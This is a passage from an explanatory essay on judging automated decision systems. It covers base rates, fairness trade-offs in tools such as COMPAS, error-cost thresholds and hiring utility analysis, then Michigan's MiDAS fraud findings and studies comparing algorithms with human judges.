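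Doctors make similar mistakes about diseases besides breast cancer. Tversky and Kahneman's *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981) describes a question put to 60 students and physicians at Harvard Medical School. Told that a test had a false positive rate of 5%, almost half said that someone who tested positive had a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer was about 2%, because the disease affected only one person in 1,000. Managers buying fraud detection software are unlikely to do better, so the vendor or regulator should do the calculation for them, using the base rate of the place where the system will run.

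When an outcome affects fewer than half of the people assessed, the most accurate policy without a test is to flag nobody. A system changes the decision only for the people it flags. Each person it flags correctly adds one correct decision, and each person it flags wrongly removes one. It follows from Meehl and Rosen's rule that the system is more accurate than flagging nobody only if more than half of its flags are correct. Only 16% of the flags from the benefits office's software are correct, so it is less accurate than flagging nobody.

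*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives an example from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Where the base rate was 45%, one cut-off on an MMPI scale classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for flagging nobody. Where the base rate was 16%, the same cut-off classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for flagging nobody.

The rule "more often right than wrong" is too strict if it decides the matter alone. At that cut-off, the scale caught every true case, and flagging nobody would have missed them all. Counting correct decisions treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but in a clinic a missed case may be much worse. For fraud accusations that take effect without review, though, the rule seems a very low minimum, and many people would want far more.

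The next table shows the specificity the software would need to meet each target if its sensitivity stayed at 95%, so that it still caught 95 of the 100 frauds.

| Share of flagged claimants who are guilty | Honest claimants accused | Specificity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 495 | 95% |
| 50% | 95 | 99.04% |
| 75% | 32 | 99.68% |
| 90% | 11 | 99.89% |
| 95% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 99% | 1 | 99.99% |

For nine in ten of the accused to be guilty, specificity has to reach about 99.9%. This means the software can wrongly flag no more than about one honest claimant in 900, where it now flags one in 20. Raising sensitivity so that the software caught all 100 frauds, while it still accused 495 honest people, would only increase the share of guilty people among those flagged from 16% to 17%. When the outcome is rare, a performance standard for accusations must therefore focus on specificity and state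 it more precisely than to the nearest whole percentage.

The office also has to know its base rate, which is hard when it investigates only some claimants. The original software's positive predictive value is 28% if 2% of claimants commit fraud, but only 9% if 0.5% do.

### How far real predictions fall short

Statisticians often summarise a system's strength as its likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 − specificity). A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by this ratio. The benefits office starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a claimant is guilty. Software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 19, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, a 16% chance of guilt. Raising that chance to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would take a likelihood ratio of 891.

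Machine learning achieves far lower ratios in one heavily studied field. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found ratios of about 6 to 10. Its figures show that the same predictive strength is more useful in some settings than in others.

| Outcome and population | Base rate over a year | Share of those flagged who have the outcome |
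|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.06% to 0.10% |
| Suicide after discharge from hospital for self-harm | 2% | 11% to 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from hospital for self-harm | 16% | 53% to 66% |

These ratios suggest that anyone who claims a ratio in the hundreds should have to produce strong evidence. They don't show what fraud software can do, because predicting fraud from payment records may well be easier than predicting suicide.

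Suicide prediction had discouraging results long before machine learning. In Alex Pokorny's 1983 study, 96.3% of the patients predicted to be at high risk did not kill themselves, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that every later study of the same design found something similar. It concludes that hospitals should stop using such assessments to choose whom to help and should instead try to give all patients adequate care. That conclusion fits a service that can help everyone, but a benefits office can't investigate everyone, so it needs some way of choosing.

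An institution can make a larger share of its positive results correct, without better software, by using the software on a group in which the outcome is more common. Vrieze compares two clinics that use the same test, with 87.5% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. In the clinic where 25% have it, the chance is 74%. The benefits office could run its software only on claimants whose employers have reported conflicting wages. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new group. The office would have to check this, because honest claimants with conflicting records may look more like fraudsters than other honest claimants do.

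It could also require a second check. Suppose another system, also with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, examines the 590 flagged claimants and makes errors independent of the first system's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 frauds again but only about 25 of the 495 honest claimants, which raises the share of flagged claimants who committed fraud from 16% to 78%. Vrieze warns that such independent evidence is rare, and Michigan's staff, who often relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, did not provide it.

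### Groups with different base rates

A performance bar might also require the system to work equally well for different groups, such as men and women. The base rate again makes this impossible in one common sense of "equally well."

The same cut-off gives different results for groups with different base rates. The software guide compares two groups of applicants who take the same two tests, with the same pass marks and the same validity. In the first group 60% of people are suitable, and in the second 45%. Among those who pass, 97% of the first group and 91% of the second are suitable.

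An institution could try to correct this by choosing a separate cut-off for each group, but that makes another measure unequal. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool whose high-risk rating means the same chance of reoffending in each group will generally have different error rates for the two groups.

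The proof takes only a few lines. Call the base rate *p* and the positive predictive value PPV. Out of *N* people, the system correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity. It wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so wrong flags divided by correct flags must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Writing this out gives:

((1 − *p*) × FPR) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

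Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity but a different *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose the tool has a PPV of 75% and a sensitivity of 60% in two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 50% would reoffend, and in group B, 30% would.

| | Group A (*p* = .5) | Group B (*p* = .3) |
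|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 60 of 700, or 8.6% |

In both groups, three in four of the people flagged would reoffend. But a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

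A regulator might insist on equal false positive rates. In that case, something else has to differ.

| Held equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV (75%) and sensitivity (60%) | False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |
| Sensitivity (60%) and false positive rate (20%) | PPV | 75% | 56% |
| PPV (75%) and false positive rate (8.6%) | Sensitivity | 26% | 60% |

In the second row, 44% of the people flagged in group B would not have reoffended, compared with 25% in group A. In the third row, the tool misses three-quarters of the people in group A who go on to reoffend. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes the trade-off in the first row: PPV and sensitivity can both be equal across the two groups, but the false positive rates then differ.

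*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends the conflict to the share of each group that the system flags. In the first row, these shares are 40% for group A and 24% for group B. When base rates differ, a system that equalises the flagged shares, the error rates or the predictive values makes the other two unequal, unless it is infallible or trivial. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates also disappears if the system never produces a false positive.

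In the Florida data that ProPublica collected, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. By the identity, if PPV and sensitivity had been equal for both groups, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

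The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any recorded outcome, whether or not the records are accurate. If arrest records exaggerate the difference in crime between two groups, a tool could have the same PPV for re-arrest in both groups but different PPVs for crime. Chouldechova's result means that unequal error rates don't prove the tool is faulty, but it doesn't establish that the tool treats people fairly.

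The difference in error rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and any other rating brings the minimum. The gap between the groups' average penalties is then the difference in how often they are rated high-risk, multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months in the example above, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve about 1.4 months more, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

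Hiring raises the same conflict, except that a "positive" result benefits the person, who gets the job. Equal PPV means that the people hired from each group perform equally well, while equal sensitivity means that suitable applicants from each group have the same chance of being hired.

A rule that a system must have "equal accuracy for all groups" is therefore incomplete, because a vendor could satisfy it by reporting whichever measure happens to be equal. The institution has to name the measure in advance and accept that others will differ. A better system reduces the conflict. If the PPV in both groups rose from 75% to 95% and sensitivity stayed at 60%, the false positive rates would fall to 3.2% in group A and 1.4% in group B. Group A's rate would still be 2.3 times group B's, because the base rates fix that ratio, but the gap would shrink from 11 percentage points to fewer than two.

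## What each kind of error costs, and to whom

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, so counting errors isn't enough to decide whether a system is good enough. An honest claimant who loses her benefit may also lose her home, while a missed fraud costs the benefits office some money. Anyone who sets a performance standard is judging how much worse one error is than the other, even if they don't state it.

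### How sure the office has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a particular claimant committed fraud. Call the cost of wrongly stopping an honest person's benefit C_FP (for false positive) and the cost of missing a fraud C_FN (for false negative). If the office stops the benefit, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Stopping the benefit does less expected harm when:

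*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability of fraud needed to justify stopping a benefit depends only on how bad wrongly stopping it is relative to missing a fraud. If wrongly stopping it is nine times as bad, the probability must exceed .9. If the two errors are equally bad, it must exceed .5, so that stopping the benefit is more likely to be right than wrong. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the probability of guilt must exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

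The same rule explains why some employers are pickier than others. According to the Texas Wesleyan chapter, employers of air traffic controllers set very strict standards and accept turning away some good people, because one bad hire could be catastrophic.

The rule applies to each person separately. If 90% of the people a system flags are guilty, those who barely reached the cut-off are less likely than that to be guilty, so the office should leave some of them alone. The rule also requires a real probability. In many products, a score of 0.9 means only "high", and the office can't use it until someone has checked that about nine in ten people who receive it are guilty.

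### Comparing systems at a stated ratio

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, used the same reasoning to score whole systems. Their measure, net benefit, is:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × (*t* ÷ (1 − *t*))

Here *N* is the number of people assessed and *t* is the threshold probability from the rule above. At a threshold of .9 the last term is 9, so one false accusation cancels out nine detected frauds. Flagging nobody scores zero, and a system with a negative score does more harm than good.

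The next table applies this to the benefits office's 10,000 claimants, 100 of whom committed fraud. The original software finds 95 of the frauds and flags 495 honest people as fraudulent. System A also finds 95 but flags only 5 honest people, and system B finds 60 and flags 1. Scores are in units of frauds found per 10,000 claimants.

| Harm of a false accusation compared with a missed fraud | Threshold | Original software | System A | System B |
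|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | −400 | 90 | 59 |
| 9 times as bad | 90% | −4,360 | 50 | 51 |
| 20 times as bad | 95% | −9,805 | −5 | 40 |

The original software is worse than no software in every row. It would be no worse only if a false accusation did less than a fifth of the harm of a missed fraud. Systems A and B are both much better than the original, but which of the two is better depends on the ratio of these harms, which further testing cannot determine.

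The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used this idea in 1884, before it had its name, when he proposed judging Finley's tornado forecasts by the profit from correct warnings minus the loss from false alarms. The forecasts gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so they were worth having if the loss from a false alarm was less than 39% of the profit from a correct warning.

Vickers and Elkin used the example of predicting whether prostate cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles. They calculated net benefit over a range of thresholds because patients differ in how they weigh the two kinds of error. A patient can reasonably decide how much worse one error is than the other, since both would happen to the same patient. In the benefits office, an honest claimant suffers from one error and the office pays for the other, yet the office usually decides how to weigh them.

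### What better hiring is worth

Researchers on hiring put a price on errors through utility analysis, which estimates, usually in money, what one selection method gains over another. Their standard formula takes its name from Hubert Brogden, who worked on it in the 1940s, and from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who extended it in 1957:

gain = *N* × *T* × *r* × SDy × *z* − cost

- *N* is the number of people hired.
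- *T* is the number of years they stay, on average.
- *r* is the validity coefficient.
- SDy is the yearly value, in money, of one standard deviation of job performance.
- *z* is the average score of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.
- The cost is what the employer spends on assessing all the applicants, including those it rejects.

Multiplying *r* by *z* gives the average hire's expected performance in standard deviations, and multiplying that by SDy converts it into the gain in money over hiring at random. Unlike the Taylor-Russell tables, the formula gives a brilliant hire more weight than an adequate one.

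When an employer hires the top-scoring fifth of applicants, their average score is 1.40 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants (*z*). Suppose one standard deviation in job performance is worth $24,000 a year (SDy) and the gain lasts one year. Structured interviews, whose scores correlate with job performance at *r* = .42, then yield .42 × $24,000 × 1.40, or about $14,100 per hire before costs. Cognitive ability tests, at .31, yield about $10,400. Over 200 hires, the totals are $2.8 million and $2.1 million.

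A perfect test would yield $33,600 per hire, so interviews capture 42% of the possible gain. Brogden proved in 1946 that this share equals the correlation between scores and performance if both follow bell curves. The correlation is usually squared and reported as 18% of the variation in performance, which makes interviews sound much less useful than they are. *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision* (Beale, 2026) uses Brogden's result to estimate how well AI systems pick out the best CVs.

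### When a cheaper machine may replace a better interviewer

An employer thinking of replacing its interviewers with software can calculate the lowest validity at which the change would pay. It divides the saving per hire by *T* × SDy × *z* and subtracts the result from the interviewers' validity. In this example, each .01 of validity is worth $336 per hire, so a saving of $500 offsets a loss of only .015 in validity. If the interviewers have a validity of .42, the software needs at least .405.

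Software with a validity of .31 would have to save about $3,700 per hire. With five applicants for each post, that is roughly $740 per applicant, which is a lot to pay for an interview. The required saving rises if people stay longer. Over three years, saving $500 offsets a loss of only .005 in validity.

The calculation can also favour software. Many employers use unstructured interviews, which have a validity of about .19. Software with a validity of .26 would be worth about $2,350 more per hire in the first year, even if it cost as much as the interviews.

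Cheap software can also assess more people. If the employer attracted 2,000 applicants of the same quality instead of 1,000, it would hire one in ten, *z* would rise to about 1.75, and software with a validity of about .34 would match structured interviews of the smaller group. This advantage shrinks if the extra applicants are weaker, as they may well be.

### Doubts about the money

SDy is the weakest number in the formula. In 1979 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and colleagues asked supervisors of US government computer programmers how much a year's work was worth from an average programmer and from one better than 85% of programmers. On a bell curve those two programmers are about one standard deviation apart, so the difference in value, about $10,400, is an estimate of SDy. Researchers later adopted a rule of thumb, 40% of salary, which gives the $24,000 used above for a job that pays $60,000.

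Few supervisors ever have to estimate the dollar value of a colleague's work, so their answers are partly guesses, and any error changes the result proportionally. If SDy is really $12,000, the interviews are worth half as much. John Boudreau pointed out in 1983 that the formula also leaves out taxes, the cost of producing more, and the lower value of gains that arrive later. Including these usually lowers the figure.

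Psychologists produce these estimates for managers, who have not always welcomed them. In *The Futility of Utility Analysis* (1994), Gary Latham and Glen Whyte gave managers a psychologist's advice about a selection method. Managers who also saw a utility analysis showing large gains were less willing to adopt the method than those who saw only the evidence of its validity. In 1997 Whyte and Latham added a presentation by an expert, and support fell again. The expert, Steven Cronshaw, replied that the managers had probably taken the presentation for a sales pitch. In 1998 Kenneth Carson and colleagues failed to reproduce the original result, and found that a clearer explanation made managers more accepting.

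These experiments are about persuasion and can't show whether the figures are right, although a manager is sensible to distrust a promise of $2.8 million based on a guess. Boudreau dealt with the uncertainty by asking how low a value could go before the decision changed, which works well here. A saving of $500 per hire offsets a validity loss of .030 if SDy is $12,000, and .007 if it is $48,000. An employer that can't value good work to the nearest $10,000 can therefore still conclude that a small saving doesn't justify noticeably worse predictions.

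### The people the formula leaves out

The formula's largest gap is that it leaves out the people the employer rejects. With structured interviews, the employer turns away 53 suitable applicants who would have got jobs under a perfect test. With the .31 method, it turns away 65. If the employer switches to save money, 12 more suitable people lose a job to someone unsuitable, and the calculation includes only what their absence costs the employer.

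Applicants as a group lose much less than 12 wages, because the number of posts is fixed and someone else gets each of those jobs. That is a fair defence of one employer making one round of choices, but a weaker one if many employers buy the same software. A person whom one interviewer dislikes for no good reason can try the next company, but a person whom a widely used program marks down may be rejected everywhere. The formula would still show a sizeable gain for every employer involved.

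Fraud detection lacks even this defence, because accusing an honest claimant doesn't give anyone else a benefit. The institution can also profit from the mistake, as Michigan's unemployment agency could when MiDAS accused people of fraud.

### Why Michigan automated fraud findings

Michigan had good reason to worry about missed fraud. Michigan Public (2011) reported that state auditors put the cost of mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office at $260 million, while the state was borrowing almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay claims. According to Carr, auditors also found that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

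One of the agency's contractors recommended automation partly to change how staff behaved. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* quotes the contractor's complaint that staff hesitated to find fraud because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant". In other words, the staff were weighing the harm of a false positive, and the contractor saw this as the problem.

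Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment that the claimant had caused by an *intentional* misrepresentation or omission. According to the court, MiDAS had no way to establish intent. Its questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, then why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. The program's rules treated claimants as guilty of fraud if they chose "I needed the money" or said that another person had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied intent. The rules did the same to claimants who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

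The software reviewed claims up to six years old, so many questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same addresses.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then demanded the benefits back, plus interest of 1% a month and a penalty of four times the overpayment, or twice the overpayment for a first finding under $500. One claimant received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties, and the agency later overturned the finding. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a man whom the agency billed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

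### How often MiDAS was wrong, and how much of it was MiDAS

The widely repeated error rate of 93% comes from the state's first review, in which reviewers overturned 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% error rate from the completed review is the better figure for the whole period.

The 85% is best read as the share of findings that the state could not support on review, which is a terrible result for a system that took people's wages. Neither figure is the share of accused people who were innocent. The federal court notes that reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to answer, and some of those claimants may have cheated. Two of the five plaintiffs in that case had admitted fraud in settlements during their bankruptcies.

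The state's documents give different figures for how many findings the computer made unaided. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described more than 20,000 of about 50,000 cases as automatic. In August the Michigan Talent Investment Agency put the number at 40,195 of 62,784, or 64%. The agency had also estimated that about 14.8% of findings might meet the definition used in an earlier lawsuit.

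This is partly because MiDAS worked in stages, and an employee could carry out almost any of them. An employee might open a case, or click to record that no reply had arrived, and leave the rest to the program. Staff who made the finding themselves applied the same decision rules as the program. Such cases have an employee's name on them, but the decision was still unaided unless the employee looked at the evidence.

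The number of people is uncertain too. The court took its figure of 67,740 individuals from a state spreadsheet. That figure almost exactly equals the sum of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed and the 4,955 cases that appeals resolved, so it probably counts cases rather than people. The Talent Investment Agency's figure of 49,910 people is safer to use.

### What the accused recovered

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. Under a settlement in February 2017, it agreed to review the old cases.

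A second federal lawsuit was brought against the contractors and officials. In December 2020 the district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed basic standards of due process, but it refused to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone affected because claimants' experiences differed too much. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their own cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*).

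The claim against the state itself went better. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights. The parties announced their $20 million settlement that October, and the court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). CBS News reported that about $6.5 million would go to lawyers. That leaves roughly $4,500 each for some 3,000 people, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

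The state had separately announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. Kohl, who represented claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency nevertheless kept collecting from some people who had missed the appeal deadline. Kohl also reports that the legislature later cut the penalty from 400% to 100%, and that federal guidance now prevents states from making such decisions without human review.

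### Who paid for the errors

Penalties and interest went into an account that the agency administered. The account held $35.1 million just before MiDAS started and $110.0 million two years later, according to *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a paper for the state legislature (Gielczyk 2019). Kohl reports growth from $3 million to more than $69 million one year after launch, but the $3 million is the 2011 balance, so Kohl credits the software with some growth that came before it. From 2015, the state also spent the money on job training.

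Employers pay into the account too, and Gielczyk says it is unknown how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused. The agency collected no penalty in many of the cases it reversed. The figures show that the agency's accounts gave it little reason to notice false accusations, though they don't prove that anyone wanted them. Auditors would report missed fraud as a loss, but a false accusation counted as income unless the claimant contested it, and most claimants never appealed.

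Suppose MiDAS made a fraud accusation against someone who had received too much by mistake, as happened in most of the reversed cases. The claimant owed the overpayment but not the penalty, which was four times as large. If missing a real fraud of the same size would have cost the state the overpayment, the false accusation was four times as bad, and under the threshold rule the agency should have been at least 80% sure before making it. Any resulting bankruptcy or lost home would raise that threshold.

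The state's own costs give a very different threshold. The $20 million settlement comes to about $450 for each of the roughly 44,100 findings the state reversed, excluding its legal and review costs. Among the four federal plaintiffs for whom the court gives a figure, the smallest initial overpayment was $4,950. Weighing these two amounts gives a threshold of about 8%, which MiDAS would have met, since about 15% of its automatic findings were upheld.

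Failing to catch ineligible claims is expensive too. After the automatic findings ended, the agency paid more than $245 million on such claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). An agency facing losses like these should not set the cost ratio from its own accounts. Either someone who also answers to claimants should set it before the agency buys the software, or the agency should have to compensate claimants promptly for losses caused by its false accusations.

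## Which human judge the system must beat

A system that makes serious mistakes may still be an improvement if the people it replaces made worse ones. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, describe a court choosing between three imperfect tools for predicting defendants' behaviour, and ask whether the answer changes if judges without a tool tend to be less accurate and more biased. It plausibly does. But a standard of "better than a human" must specify which human, because people differ a great deal in how well they predict.

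### One system, five verdicts

Suppose the employer with 200 posts and 1,000 applicants is considering software whose scores correlate with job performance at .26, the corrected figure for the machine-learning models that Campion reviewed. Under the Taylor-Russell model, the employer would make 129 good hires using the software. The table compares the software with five alternatives, using the revised averages from research on hiring.

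| Alternative | Validity | Good hires out of 200 | The software makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 100 | 29 more |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 121 | 8 more |
| Structured interview | .42 | 147 | 18 fewer |
| Formula combining six selection methods | .61 | 169 | 40 fewer |
| Structured interview at its best | .66 | 175 | 46 fewer |

The last row uses the top of the usual range for structured interviews, which only about one setting in ten exceeds.

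An employer that now relies on unstructured interviews could buy this software and truthfully claim that it beats the people it replaced. But the employer would still make 18 fewer good hires than if it had taught those people to ask every applicant the same job-related questions. Comparing the system with whoever would otherwise have handled the case shows whether the switch makes decisions worse, but this standard is too easy on institutions with poor procedures, because it lets them install software that decides almost as badly as their staff. A better standard is the best procedure the institution could realistically run.

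The best individual judge is a harder standard to apply, because someone has to identify that person and the top scorer may only have been lucky. If 20 reviewers are each right 80% of the time and an auditor checks 100 decisions by each, the top scorer will typically get about 87 right despite being no more skilled than the others.

Some judges do outperform an algorithm, however. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When overriding it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. The case for letting that algorithm decide alone would therefore hold if it had to beat the average judge, but not if it had to beat the best tenth. No court can send every defendant to its best judges, so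 it makes more sense to learn what those judges do differently than to require software to beat them before it is used.

### Formulas against experts

The baselines should include a simple formula, because formulas have usually matched or beaten experts since researchers began comparing the two. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical rule did at least about as well as the experts in all but one.

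Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method relies on a person's informal judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method follows a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The methods differ in how they combine the facts, so a mechanical method can include a human interviewer's rating as an input.

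*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies the choice of method made little difference to accuracy, which still favours mechanical methods when they are cheaper.

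Neither review shows how large the gap is in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome for employees or students. The experts had at least as much information as the formula, often more, and they knew the jobs and organisations involved.

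The table gives two estimates for formulas, both adjusted for chance patterns in the original data. The higher one applies if the employer keeps refining the weights as data accumulate, and the lower one applies if the employer fits the weights once and reuses them on new people.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, refined | Formula, fitted once | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
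| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The employer with 200 posts would make about 131 good hires at a correlation of .28 and about 150 at .44. All of these correlations are uncorrected, so the real gap is probably wider.

If the employer fits the formula only once, the experts did as well as the formula in two of the five rows. Some individual experts also did well. In a 1943 study, counsellors' predictions of students' grades correlated with the actual grades at .69, compared with .70 for the formula. In a 1964 study of only 38 students, academic staff beat the formula by .74 to .54. The evidence on training covers just 188 people, and much of the rest is decades old. Overall, the evidence supports a claim about the average expert, most firmly for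 job performance.

### Why the experts lose

Psychologists explain the gap with the lens model, which pictures a judge looking at a future outcome through a set of clues, such as test scores and interview answers. The model splits a judge's validity into parts:

judge's validity ≈ validity of the best formula × match in weights × consistency

The match in weights is how closely the judge's typical weighting of the clues agrees with the best weighting. Consistency is how closely the judge's actual decisions follow that typical weighting. The full equation adds a term for insight that the formula misses, which Kuncel and colleagues report is usually zero or very small.

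Suppose the best formula has a validity of .44, and a judge scores .80 on both match and consistency. The judge's validity is then .44 × .80 × .80, or .28, the same as the average for experts predicting job performance. Now suppose the employer replaces the judge with a formula that copies the judge's typical weights. The formula is perfectly consistent, so validity rises to .44 × .80, or .35, even though the formula contains nothing the judge didn't already know. Since 1970, researchers have repeatedly found that such formulas predict better than the judges they copy. When a judge departs from habit because one candidate seems to call for it, the departure usually makes the prediction worse.

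Meehl gave the standard example of when a person is right to override a formula. A formula may predict correctly that a certain professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. People can notice exceptions that a formula can't account for, but they also think they see exceptions where there are none.

Kuncel and colleagues know of no evidence for a related defence of experts, that a formula would go out of date as jobs change. They point out that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless a weight changes from positive to negative. An employer with too little data to fit weights can take them from published research or ask several experts to set them in advance.

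An employer can cancel out much of the noise in human judgement by having several judges rate every candidate separately and averaging their ratings. With three judges who have the same habits, validity in the example rises from .28 to about .32. A system could therefore beat one judge but not the average of three.

Judges also disagree with each other, sometimes widely. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. The two judges heard similar groups of people, so they can't both have been right. The outcome of a case depended largely on which judge was assigned to it, and an average error rate for the court would not describe either judge.

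This research doesn't support every kind of software. Its formulas were mostly weighted sums of a few scores, and part of their advantage was that the same facts always gave the same answer. A language model marking CVs may lack this consistency. Talenteria's scores for one unchanged CV, for example, varied.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of an algorithm with working judges. It used records of 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges deciding on release before trial to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers had a fairly clear criterion for comparing the algorithm with the judges. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record, earlier failures to appear and age, but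 no other demographic facts.

The judges made some large errors. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of these released defendants failed to appear in court.

A full comparison is harder, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. If they use this information well, the people they jail are riskier than released people with identical records, and an algorithm that learned only from released people will underestimate the risk of those jailed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

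Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Within a court, cases reach judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants.

1. Out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 fail to appear.
2. Strict judges release only 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. Jailing ten more people has prevented three failures.
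3. The researchers take the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and let the algorithm pick the ten it considers riskiest.
4. All ten were in fact released, so the records show what they did. If six of them failed to appear, the algorithm would have prevented six failures by jailing ten people, twice as many as the strict judges prevented.

In the real data, the algorithm also chose better than the stricter judges. The comparison didn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done. But the method can only test jailing *more* people, and it leaves the lenient judges' own detentions in place, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do alone.

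To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers assumed they would have failed to appear at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. These are the study's most quoted figures, but they are less certain than the comparison with strict judges. The researchers also checked how much the gain would shrink if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

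They also built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions, and it too outperformed the judges, as one would expect from the lens model. The judges had more information than the algorithm, but they used it so inconsistently that their decisions were still worse.

Some institutions can collect the missing outcomes directly. The benefits office could investigate a random sample of claimants whom neither its staff nor its software has flagged, to estimate how much fraud both miss. Releasing defendants at random for the same purpose would be much harder to justify.

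### Volunteers against COMPAS

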